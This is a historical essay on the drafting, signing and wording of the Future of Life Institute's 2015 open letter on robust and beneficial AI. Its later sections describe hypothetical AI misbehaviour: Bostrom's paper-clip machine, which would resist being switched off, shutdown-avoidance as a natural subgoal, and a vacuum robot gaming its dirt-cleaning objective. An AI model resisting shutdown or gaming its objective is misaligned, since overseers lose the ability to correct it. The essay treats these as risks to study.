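# How the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI was drafted and worded

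## What was being said about AI risk before the letter?

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a four-paragraph open letter whose signers call for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The institute (FLI) published it on 11 January 2015, six days after the end of a closed conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. (FLI's website now dates the letter to October 2015, but the institute posted its notice of the letter, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), on 11 January.) More than 8,000 people eventually signed, among them the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and the three founders of DeepMind. The letter's strongest word of warning is "pitfalls". This seems odd, because eight months earlier two of the people most involved in the letter had put their names to a newspaper article that raised the possibility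 that AI would be the last event in human history.

FLI was less than a year old at the time. CIO Australia's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, a news story about the letter, describes it as a volunteer-run organisation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in the spring of 2014 with his wife, the psychology researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark; Anthony Aguirre, another physicist; Viktoriya Krakovna, then a graduate student at Harvard; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. Tegmark later recalled that about thirty students, professors and other thinkers came to his house for a first brainstorming session on 15 March. They broadly agreed that, whatever FLI did about nuclear weapons or biotechnology, its first big goal should be to make research on AI risk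 mainstream. FLI launched publicly in an MIT auditorium on 24 May, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*).

None of the five founders was an established AI researcher, so they needed allies who were. The most important was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had co-written the field's standard textbook. Russell had long been uneasy. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he recalls that the textbook's first edition, from 1994, had a section headed "What if we do succeed?", which he wrote because people in AI did not seem to be thinking much about the question. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, had co-chaired the field's own inquiry into its long-term future. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was not a researcher, but he had a very large audience and would soon give money to the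 cause.

*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. One argument that it could arrive suddenly goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that smart machines would design still smarter ones, which would then do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future, so a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if civilisation recovered. *AI safety* is research on preventing AI systems, including ones more capable than people, from causing serious harm.

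### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had already tried once to discuss AI risk calmly. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its terms of reference included the prospect that machines would reach "human-level" abilities or surpass them. Horvitz's reasons were partly defensive. He told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that the field would eventually have to make some statement because people who worried about intelligent machines were growing more vocal. He also compared technologists' talk of superhuman AI with the Rapture.

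The panel worked by email and phone for some months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The organisers chose Asilomar mainly because it was a pleasant place to think, and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said the only parallel was a shared sense of responsibility. The biologists had needed to act urgently because their new power had come suddenly, while AI had progressed steadily, at a pace its own practitioners openly called somewhat disappointing.

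That interim report is the best record of what the panel thought. One of the panel's three subgroups considered fears found among the public and in science fiction. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the writer Vernor Vinge's name for the moment when smarter-than-human machines end the human era) and any large-scale loss of control. They suggested that scientists should explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn people's attention to nearer problems. The other two subgroups dealt with those problems: criminals using AI to build better malware, privacy, the handover of control between people and machines, and legal liability when an autonomous system does damage.

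The panellists still agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", because technical work on the idea might show how likely it was. This fits a little awkwardly with the advice to reassure the public, since it is hard to be confident that an event is improbable before it has been clearly defined.

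The members also disagreed among themselves. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a computer scientist who knew several of them reports asking one panellist, David McAllester, about machines that outthink people. McAllester was certain it would happen eventually and thought it could come within a couple of decades. The experts at the meeting had mostly wanted to calm the discussion, but the *Times* ran a front-page article about scientists worrying that machines may outsmart man. The blogger complained that it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". That was fair to say of the headline and the opening, though further down the reporter did say that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences.

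The panel is relevant to the letter for its members as well as its conclusions. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Eight of them are among the prominent signatories FLI names under the 2015 letter: Horvitz, Selman, Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and David Parkes.

### The warnings of 2014

Five years later the warnings became much more prominent, and FLI helped produce the first of them. By Tegmark's later account, his MIT colleague Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, suggested at the March meeting that they begin with an op-ed. Tegmark recruited Russell, whom he had not yet met, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. *The New York Times* and many other American papers rejected the piece, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and it reached the top of the site's front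 page.

The British version, The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, followed on 1 May 2014 under a headline that attributed the words to Hawking alone. The article was prompted by a Johnny Depp film. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Success in creating AI would be the biggest event humanity had seen, they wrote, but "it might also be the last" unless people learned to avoid the dangers.

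Much of the article is more measured than its reputation. It names autonomous weapons as the near-term concern and economic dislocation as the medium-term one, and it discusses the benefits at some length. For the long term, it argues that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, so nothing fundamental rules out machines that improve their own design. It raises the possibility that such machines could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. It argues that the effect of AI depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on whether anyone can. It also criticizes how little serious research on these questions was being done outside a few nonprofit institutes, one of which was the weeks-old FLI. Russell was the only one of the four authors who worked in AI.

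That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made a book-length case for the same fear in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He called the challenge of intelligent machines "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", a line quoted in a review that Transcend reposted. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) reports that Bostrom asks in the title of his eighth chapter whether doom is the default outcome, and suggests that it may be. His argument is based on what would help a machine reach its goal, whatever the goal was. An AI built to make as many paper clips as possible, for example, would benefit from having more raw material, being more intelligent and being impossible to switch off. A capable enough machine might therefore, without any hostility,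 get rid of people and turn everything within reach into paper clips.

Musk may have helped the book reach readers outside philosophy sooner. He recommended it on Twitter over the first weekend of August, which was a month before its American release according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). He wrote that people needed to be "super careful" with AI, which he thought was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet, also reproduced in Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014), he hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought this increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to something bigger.

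Musk went further at an MIT symposium on Friday 24 October, saying that if he had to guess at humanity's "biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported the remark the following Monday. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it does not work out. Musk also wanted governments to begin regulating AI, and he said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* recounts. This was probably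 very unwelcome publicity for researchers who wanted a quiet discussion of verification methods.

### How AI researchers took it

Some of them answered in print within weeks. Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor whose company had made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* for Robohub in November 2014. He was irritated by "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", and he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. He argued that a machine would have to understand the world and human motives to outwit people, and he thought this was most likely centuries away. Deep learning, the method behind the recent advances, could pick out images with cats in them, but it gave a machine no grasp of what a cat is and no wants of its own. A Roomba cleans the floor on schedule without knowing that people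 or houses exist.

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, replied to Musk and Hawking in December, a month before he signed FLI's letter. The University of Washington's computer science department reposted extracts in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and introduced them as a refutation of "AI fear-mongering". Etzioni argued that the dystopians confuse intelligence with autonomy. He compared expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to make its own calculations, and said the software of the day could not pass a fourth-grader's science test.

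Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malice, so these replies miss it on that point. His paper-clip machine has no purposes of its own and does what its builders told it to do, far too well. Russell told Quanta Magazine in March 2015 that the most convincing form of the worry was that people would build a system extremely good at pursuing a goal that is not quite right. Brooks's point about timing is stronger, because it applies whether or not a machine is malicious. But he also wrote that the time scale of AI was "a completely open question", and he cited an analysis of 95 past predictions to show that experts guess no better than anyone else. That weakens his own estimate of "centuries" as much as anybody's "decades". Musk's demon did sound malicious, and readers who knew the subject only from the headlines were unlikely to have encountered Bostrom's version of it.

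Some practical fears lay behind the irritation. Horvitz (2014) gave the best statement of them from the time in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for a long-running project he was setting up at Stanford. One of his questions for study was how public anxiety about loss of control might "lead to a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He thought people would die as a result, because hospitals and carmakers were already slow to adopt methods that worked, and he expected the harm from such delays to keep outweighing the harms people worried about. He doesn't mention grants, and there is little direct evidence from these years that researchers feared for their funding, though a field in shutdown would plainly lose it. Still, he wrote, "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," and he listed the loss of control of AI systems as a topic for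 research.

Concern about a frightened public predated Hawking's article. In 2009 Paul Berg, the biochemist who had organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened as it had over genetically modified food, where the two sides now talked past each other. Berg was arguing for speaking early, but one could accept his example and still disagree about whether an article like Hawking's would calm people or harden their opposition.

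The effect of ridicule is harder to document, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Tegmark later wrote that many of the AI researchers he knew who had some concern hesitated to voice it for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes. He was not a neutral witness, and he wrote this after the letter had succeeded. But the tone of the public exchanges, including Horvitz's reference to the Rapture and Brooks's charge of fear mongering, makes the hesitation easy to believe.

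Opinion within the field was also changing, for reasons that had little to do with Musk. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that in 2008–09 the warnings came from outside AI and the panellists found them "too alarmist". According to Selman, a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. This meant, he says, that researchers could finally use decades of planning and reasoning methods that had assumed a machine could see and hear. More of his colleagues now thought human-level AI was approaching, but he reported that they had no consensus on what to do about it.

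## Who wrote the letter, and how did it reach its signers?

FLI spent the rest of 2014 drawing up a list of research that people in AI could agree was worth doing. Most of the evidence for this comes from Max Tegmark's epilogue to his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He writes that FLI wanted researchers to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start immediately.

FLI ended up with two texts that have nearly the same title. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a paper of about a dozen pages by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. It lists questions for economists, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists to work on. The open letter has the same title with "An Open Letter" added. Its signers recommend this kind of research and attach the paper, which they call the "research priorities document", as a source of examples.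 There is fairly good evidence about how the paper was written, but very little about how the letter was.

### Planning in 2014

By Tegmark's account, FLI collected ideas for AI safety research from around the world and asked for comments on the growing list. Russell and a group of young volunteers then helped condense it into a document for the conference to discuss. Tegmark singles out János Krámar, Richard Mallah and Dewey, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

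A footnote in the January 2015 version of the Future of Life Institute's research priorities document lists Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as the drafters of the initial version, Krámar and Mallah as the source of "major input", and 17 other people as having given feedback. Those 17 had differing views. They included Horvitz, who had commissioned the panel whose members wanted to reassure the public, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit devoted to the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), its researchers wrote a series of papers on their technical agenda to prepare for the conference. The published document cites six MIRI reports from 2014.

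FLI planned the conference for at least six months, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its eleven-member scientific committee included both chairs of the AAAI panel, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Tegmark spent much of the run-up phoning and Skyping AI researchers, because he needed a critical mass to accept before others would want to come.

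He also approached Elon Musk, after Musk's August tweet about *Superintelligence*. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and attend the conference, and said he might pay for a research programme that FLI could announce there. The funding nearly fell through on 27 December, six days before the meeting, when Musk told Tegmark by phone that a safety programme might create a false sense of security, so he didn't think it would work. They talked it over until the call dropped. Musk then sent an email offering $5 million over three years and suggesting they make it $10 million.

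### The Puerto Rico meeting and its rules

About 80 people came to San Juan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page lists five three-hour sessions, separated by free time and breakout groups on the beach. Saturday began with an overview, in which Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI, and ended with a session on AI's effects on jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, discussed how and when anyone might create human-level AI. The organisers asked them to leave questions about what would happen afterwards, and about machines' goals, for the four o'clock session. That session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. The last session, on Monday morning, covered law and ethics.

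The programme has no slot for the letter or the research priorities document. Tegmark writes that participants' comments improved the document, so groups may well have reviewed it on the beach. But the breakout groups had only fifteen minutes each afternoon to report back, and no record of those reports seems to be public.

FLI did not admit journalists. Tegmark traces this decision to Musk's appearance at MIT in October, where Musk talked about space for an hour and answered one off-topic question about AI at the end, but most of the coverage was about his remark that AI was "summoning the demon." Tegmark concluded that reporters had an incentive to look for divisions, while FLI was trying to find common ground.

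Popular Science called the meeting "genuinely secretive" and reported that, even in the week of the letter's release, the organisers would not provide a complete list of attendees. But much of the secrecy didn't last. On 11 January, the day the letter came out, Galef announced in *AI Conference* (2015) that the meeting had taken place and that most of the speakers had posted their talks. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) gives participants' names and biographies. By 16 January, McMillan had reported in Wired that Musk had taken the stage to discuss an intelligence explosion (*AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, 2015).

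The discussions are still closed because FLI imposed the Chatham House Rule, which ordinarily lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they do not reveal who said it. Tegmark describes FLI's rule in much the same way, but the wording on the conference page is stricter: "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". Under the ordinary rule, an attendee could report that several people had objected to a phrase in the letter, but FLI's written version would require the attendee to ask them first.

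Under either version of the rule, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark have been free since 2015 to describe their own work on the letter, including what they changed and why. The rule may therefore explain why there is no record of objections from the floor, but not why there is no drafting history. Perhaps nobody thought anyone would want a drafting history.

### Signing in San Juan

Tegmark writes only one sentence about the signing, saying that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) passed the letter around and, to the organisers' delight, almost everyone signed. FLI writes in its review of 2015 that "essentially everyone" had signed by the end of the conference. An attendee's entry on the Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) also describes the letter as "circulated at the conference".

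As a rough check, 64 of the 79 people FLI names in the conference photograph are among the 112 early signatories whose names AI Magazine later printed. The other 15 include several speakers and panellists, among them the AI researcher Richard Sutton, the economist Robin Hanson, Andrew McAfee of MIT and the lawyer David Vladeck. This doesn't show that any of them refused, since they may have signed later or the magazine may have left them out. Still, "almost everyone" looks like the safer description.

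FLI probably also collected signatures outside the meeting before the public release. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported "over 70" signatories on 11 January. They included Hawking, Horvitz and Norvig, none of whom is in the photograph.

Nobody seems to have recorded when during the weekend people signed. The timing matters because the participants learned on Sunday evening that a large donation for AI safety research was coming. People who signed on Saturday probably didn't know about the money, but those who signed on Monday did.

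### Musk's gift and the public release

Tegmark had scheduled the announcement of the gift for 7 p.m. on Sunday, at the end of the session on an intelligence explosion. Shortly before the session, Musk's assistant called to warn that Musk might not be able to go through with the announcement. SpaceX was due to launch a rocket in two days and hoped to land its first stage on a ship at sea, which no one had done before. The company didn't want other news about Musk to distract from the launch. Aguirre pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want media attention either.

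They agreed that Musk would announce a donation without giving an amount, so that it would hardly be news. Tegmark would then hold everyone to secrecy for nine days if the rocket reached the space station, and for longer if it exploded on launch. He invoked the Chatham House Rule for this, which stretched it a good deal, since the rule normally lets people repeat what they hear as long as they don't attribute it. When the panel finished, Tegmark told the audience that after so much talk of serious risks they needed something more cheerful before the banquet, and gave Musk the microphone.

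The rocket flew, though its first stage broke up while trying to land. On 11 January FLI opened the letter to the public, and Musk tweeted a link to it with the words "World's top artificial intelligence developers sign open letter calling for AI-safety research". Volunteers working in shifts between India and Boston checked the new signatures by hand and removed joke entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". On 15 January Musk tweeted a link to FLI's announcement of the gift, now stated as $10 million.

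The letter was public for four days before the donation was announced. The people who had been in San Juan already knew about it but could not tell anyone. During those four days, Popular Science wrote that FLI wanted researchers to explore the question of superintelligence, but "not with any particular urgency". When the news of the donation came out, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action.

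The gift was for the kind of research the letter recommended. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, written a few days later, reports that FLI planned to award most of the grants to AI researchers and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI's call for proposals reused much of the research priorities document; the letter's four paragraphs were too general for this use. Open Philanthropy, a funder that had sent people to San Juan and later added to Musk's gift, reproduces the call's list of topics. The list's computer science headings match the document's: verification, validity, security and control. About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, and 37 won grants.

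### Who wrote it

Only Quanta Magazine names a single drafter. In the introduction to its interview with Russell, it says he "drafted and became the first signatory of" the letter. This is good evidence, since the interviewer had just talked to Russell, who could have asked for a correction. But the wording is the interviewer's, and the interviewer could have confused the letter with the research priorities document, which has almost the same title and lists Russell as its first author.

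The claim that Russell signed first is weaker. It probably comes from the published list of signatories, where he is first and Musk is 37th, which matches Quanta's description of Musk as the 37th signatory. AI Magazine printed the Future of Life Institute letter in its winter 2015 issue, with an editor's note that the earliest names appeared in order of signing. That is hard to believe, because the names seem to be grouped by position and affiliation. Russell is followed by the president of AAAI, a former president, Selman and the president of another large AI society. The three founders of DeepMind are next to one another, and so are the two founders of Vicarious, a Californian AI start-up. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three leaders of deep learning, come next. None of them is in the San Juan photograph, yet they precede dozens of people who are. Tegmark, who organised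 the whole thing, is 100th. The staff of MIRI form one block and most of the Future of Humanity Institute's form another.

Somebody almost certainly arranged at least the top of this list to put eminent AI researchers first. The order shows whom FLI wanted readers to notice, but not who started writing the letter in San Juan.

The list of signers also seems to be the source of another account of who wrote the letter. AI Magazine's website recommends citing the Future of Life Institute letter as the work of ten authors, from Russell to Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, who are simply the first ten names on the list. Seven of them did draft or comment on the research priorities document, but Tegmark and Dewey, who co-wrote it, are missing from the citation. The citation probably just fills in the author field for a letter with thousands of signatures.

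Press reports that credit FLI are right about who issued the letter, but they don't establish who wrote it. The letter is on FLI's website, with Tegmark as the contact for questions. Popular Science, which interviewed Selman, reports that he contributed to both the letter and the research document. The document's footnote supports the claim about the document, but the magazine is the only source for his work on the letter, and it gives no details of what he contributed.

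The best evidence of the letter's origin is its close match with the research priorities document. Its first three paragraphs follow that document's introduction almost word for word, and only its closing one-sentence paragraph has no counterpart there. The differences are small. On how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls, the document has "valuable to investigate" and the letter has "important to research". The word "decision-theoretic" appears only in the letter's list of the field's methods. The document is presented as a continuation of earlier efforts, while the letter recommends "expanded research".

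In the version that appeared in AI Magazine, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) document "was the basis for an open letter", so the letter's text probably came from the document. The best-supported account is that Russell drafted the letter by adapting an introduction he had written with Dewey and Tegmark, and that FLI then issued it. Selman may well have suggested changes. If Quanta was wrong and someone else adapted the introduction, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark would still have written most of the letter's sentences.

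It is less clear whether they wrote the letter before the conference or during it. MIRI describes a consensus at the meeting that "resulted in" the letter, and a signatory whose article the Lifeboat Foundation reposted calls it "the product of a four-day conference". Both phrases suggest that the participants composed it in San Juan, but people used such phrases loosely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), CSER's executive director, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on FLI's website, that the conference "resulted in" the research priorities, although by Tegmark's account FLI had a version of these before anyone arrived. One person could have adapted the introduction in an afternoon, so the letter could date from December or from the Saturday night.

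There is some reason to doubt that the participants reworked the letter much. Two years later FLI drew up a list of AI principles around a second conference, and Tegmark describes at length how the attendees proposed rival versions and voted on them. He describes nothing like that for the letter, and he probably would have if the 80 participants had negotiated its wording. This is an argument from silence, but it suggests that most of them signed the text more or less as they received it.

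### Changes after the release

The research priorities document attached to the letter was still changing after thousands of people had signed. The Future of Life Institute's PDF of the document is marked "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after public signing began.

The January changes were probably small. Around 18 January, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted several sentences from the document, some with page numbers, and the same sentences are on the same pages of the later PDF. But the campaign quoted only the parts about near-term robustness and weapons, so the section on long-term research, which covers machines that surpass people, could have changed more.

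The version in AI Magazine at the end of the year has more obvious additions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark ask whether autonomous weapons would become the preferred tool of "oppressors or terrorists". They had already cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, as a warning against confident predictions. They now add that he did so less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They also add a conclusion, in which they say that the research agenda has been called "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest" the description.

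The letter shows no sign of such revision. The text in AI Magazine matches the one on the Future of Life Institute's website, apart from punctuation and a page reference that the magazine added, and the sentences Quanta quoted in the spring are the same in both. FLI's page for the letter is now dated 28 October 2015, but the conference page has a similar date, 12 October 2015, so both dates probably come from FLI moving or rebuilding its website that autumn, not from a revision.

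No earlier draft of the letter or minutes of the meeting appear to be public, so this account relies on Tegmark's epilogue, which he wrote two years after the event, having organised it and seen it succeed. His dates sometimes differ from other people's. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* reports that 33 people met at his home in April 2014 and decided to form FLI. Tegmark puts the first such gathering in March, and recalls that he and his wife had already agreed to start FLI over sushi with Viktoriya Krakovna. This discrepancy does not affect the history of the letter. It would be much more useful to know whether any draft used a stronger word than "pitfalls", but neither Tegmark nor his co-authors seem to have addressed that in public.

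## What does the letter say?

The Future of Life Institute letter is about 450 words long, and its recommendation comes three-quarters of the way through. Most of the text before that describes AI research in terms few AI researchers would have disputed.

### The four paragraphs

The first paragraph recounts the field's history in technical terms. The signers write that AI research has concentrated for about twenty years on building "intelligent agents", which are systems that perceive and act in some environment. They tie intelligence to what statisticians and economists call rationality, or "the ability to make good decisions, plans, or inferences". They credit recent progress to probabilistic methods, shared theory, more data and faster computers, and list six successes, including speech recognition, machine translation and robots that walk.

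Accepting the letter's definition of intelligence commits a signatory to little, but the definition matters later. A decision is good or bad relative to some goal, and the definition doesn't specify where the goal comes from or require consciousness or malice. People who agreed with Rodney Brooks that machines have no wants of their own could accept it, as could people who feared Bostrom's paper-clip machine.

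The signers begin the second paragraph by saying that once AI products are good enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, so companies invest more in research. They then make the letter's only claim about what people in the field agree on, reporting a "broad consensus" that the field is "progressing steadily" and will probably affect society more and more. They do not claim a consensus that AI is dangerous or that human-level AI is coming.

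The letter's word "steadily" is cautious. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) says the same loop of success and investment "could dramatically speed progress", and adds that new systems had repeatedly surprised researchers. A sceptic would find the letter's wording easier to accept, and a believer in existential risk could accept it too, since steady progress would also reach human level if it continued long enough.

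In the rest of the paragraph, the signers argue that the potential benefits are "huge" because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and AI may magnify that intelligence enough to end disease and poverty. They conclude that it is important to research how to get the benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The stated reason for the research is AI's great potential, so a signatory doesn't have to believe in any particular danger. But the premise about intelligence can also support a fear. In *AI*, a later set of slides, Russell starts from "Everything we have is the product of intelligence", lists the benefits, and soon asks whether gorillas are glad they created humans.

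In the third paragraph, the signers write that progress has made it timely to study how AI can benefit society as well as how to make it more capable, and they mention the AAAI panel as an earlier example of such thinking. They call for "expanded research" to make sure that AI systems are "robust and beneficial" as they become more capable. They point to the research priorities document for examples and note that the work will need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

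It's a little unclear how much of that document a signatory endorses. The signers write only that it "gives many examples" of research that can help, so a person could presumably sign while thinking a few of the examples weren't worth pursuing. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe a stronger commitment than the one people signed when they write, in the AI Magazine version of the Future of Life Institute document, that the letter collected its 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here".

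In the one-sentence last paragraph, the signers call this research important and timely, and say that people can start on "concrete research directions" today. The sentence doesn't specify which directions are ready, so a sceptic who might have objected to "today" because they thought research on superintelligence was premature could think of self-driving cars and agree. A common reply to worries about superintelligence was that it was too early to do anything useful about it, and Russell includes this reply in his slides, in a list of reasons people give for not paying attention.

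### Societal benefit, neutrality and robustness

Much of the agreement among the letter's signers depends on a few phrases that someone worried about superintelligence would understand differently from someone worried only about faulty software.

To a reader thinking about the software of 2015, "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" is about who gains from AI products and whether good ones reach the public at all. The Future of Life Institute document gives the example that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes, so lawyers need to work out liability rules that would let the safer cars be sold. An early signatory writing in The Conversation gives greater prosperity as an example of benefit, "even for those put out of work".

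A person worried about superintelligence would put more weight on "maximizing". Anyone who wants the largest possible benefit has to subtract the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If AI could improve life for every future generation, then even a small chance of permanent ruin greatly reduces the expected benefit, and preventing ruin may be the most beneficial thing a researcher can do. The phrase has no time limit, so it allows this calculation without requiring it. It also leaves open how to count unequal gains, so an economist worried about inequality could sign the letter, and so could an executive who cared only about total output.

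The signers also write that AI research has so far focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". Such techniques work for whatever goal someone gives them. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program, which Russell discusses in his Quanta Magazine interview, receives the score of an Atari game and learns to increase it, but nothing in the learning method depends on the number being a game score. Russell points out that in economics, statistics and control theory, the goal also comes from outside.

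The same image classifier might sort holiday photographs or help a weapon choose targets, and the signers suggest that its inventors should care which. This neutrality is a matter of professional responsibility for people worried about present-day software. It is itself dangerous if the worry is superintelligence, because a method that gets better at pursuing any goal also gets better at pursuing a harmful one, such as the paper-clip machine's.

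The letter's title uses the phrase "robust and beneficial". Engineers call a system robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from the ones they planned for. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, divides those conditions into "known unknowns", which are uncertainties the computer can reason about, and "unknown unknowns", which its model of the world leaves out. A car that can handle snow is robust in this ordinary sense. For someone worried about superintelligence, the changing conditions include the machine's own abilities, so a robust system would have to stay safe after rewriting its own code many times. "Beneficial" can likewise mean that a product does its users and the public some good, or that a machine able to act on the whole world has goals that include everything people care about.

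The drafters are more exact in the Future of Life Institute document. They explain that a proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with a valid proof can still go wrong if the assumptions are false, as when a car's designers assume that it can see the lane markings and then it snows. It can also go wrong if the requirements are the wrong ones. The drafters give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, so its designers should have asked for a clean floor instead.

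The drafters discuss both false assumptions and wrong requirements under the heading "validity", though the first is roughly a failure of robustness and the second is roughly a failure to be beneficial. Someone who worries only about faulty software can agree with all of this. The disagreement is about how much harm wrong requirements could do.

The drafters admit that nobody can prove ψ is the right requirement, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against. Yet in their introduction they call AI robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". The letter omits that clause, which is probably the most important difference between the two texts. The drafters don't seem to have explained the omission. Without the clause, an engineer could sign in favour of robust AI without believing that anybody can guarantee its benefits.

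### How a sceptic and a believer could both sign

The recommendation ends with a plain-English summary: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". "What we want" could mean the instruction we gave or the result we had in mind, and these can differ. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ gives the example of an order to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs. One solution is to close the bridges from five to ten every morning, which would reduce traffic but prevent people from getting to work.

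Russell described to Quanta Magazine a family's domestic robot that has hungry children to feed, finds nothing in the fridge and puts the cat in the oven. Someone who thinks that machines able to outwit people are centuries away can consider this case, and so can someone who thinks that they could arrive within decades and wipe everyone out.

The sceptic sees the robot as a defective product because it carried out its task but ignored something any person would have known. Russell says one or two incidents like this would stop people buying domestic robots, so manufacturers have a strong financial reason to prevent them. The sceptic wants AI systems to do what their owners want, and can sign the letter without any view on superintelligence.

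The believer sees the same mistake and worries about a more capable machine making it. The family can switch this robot off, but Bostrom had argued that a more capable machine would benefit from being impossible to switch off. The Future of Life Institute document calls avoiding shutdown a "natural subgoal". If such a machine were much cleverer than the family and its goal left out something as obvious as the cat's value, they might get no chance to correct it. The believer therefore reads "must" as a condition of survival and also signs the letter.

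They would then want to fund different things. The research priorities document has the same four computer science headings in its short-term and long-term parts, and the examples under them split fairly neatly between these two people's priorities.

| Heading | What the sceptic would fund | What the believer would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proofs that a self-driving car's software meets its specification | Proofs that still hold after a system has repeatedly modified itself |
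| Validity: are those the right requirements? | Simplified rules for what a car should do in an emergency | Ways for a powerful machine to learn human values |
| Security: can outsiders manipulate the system? | Defences against malware and intrusions | "Containers" for an AI that might itself try to do harm |
| Control: can people intervene once it is running? | Safe handovers between a car and its driver | Systems that do not resist being shut down or given a new purpose |

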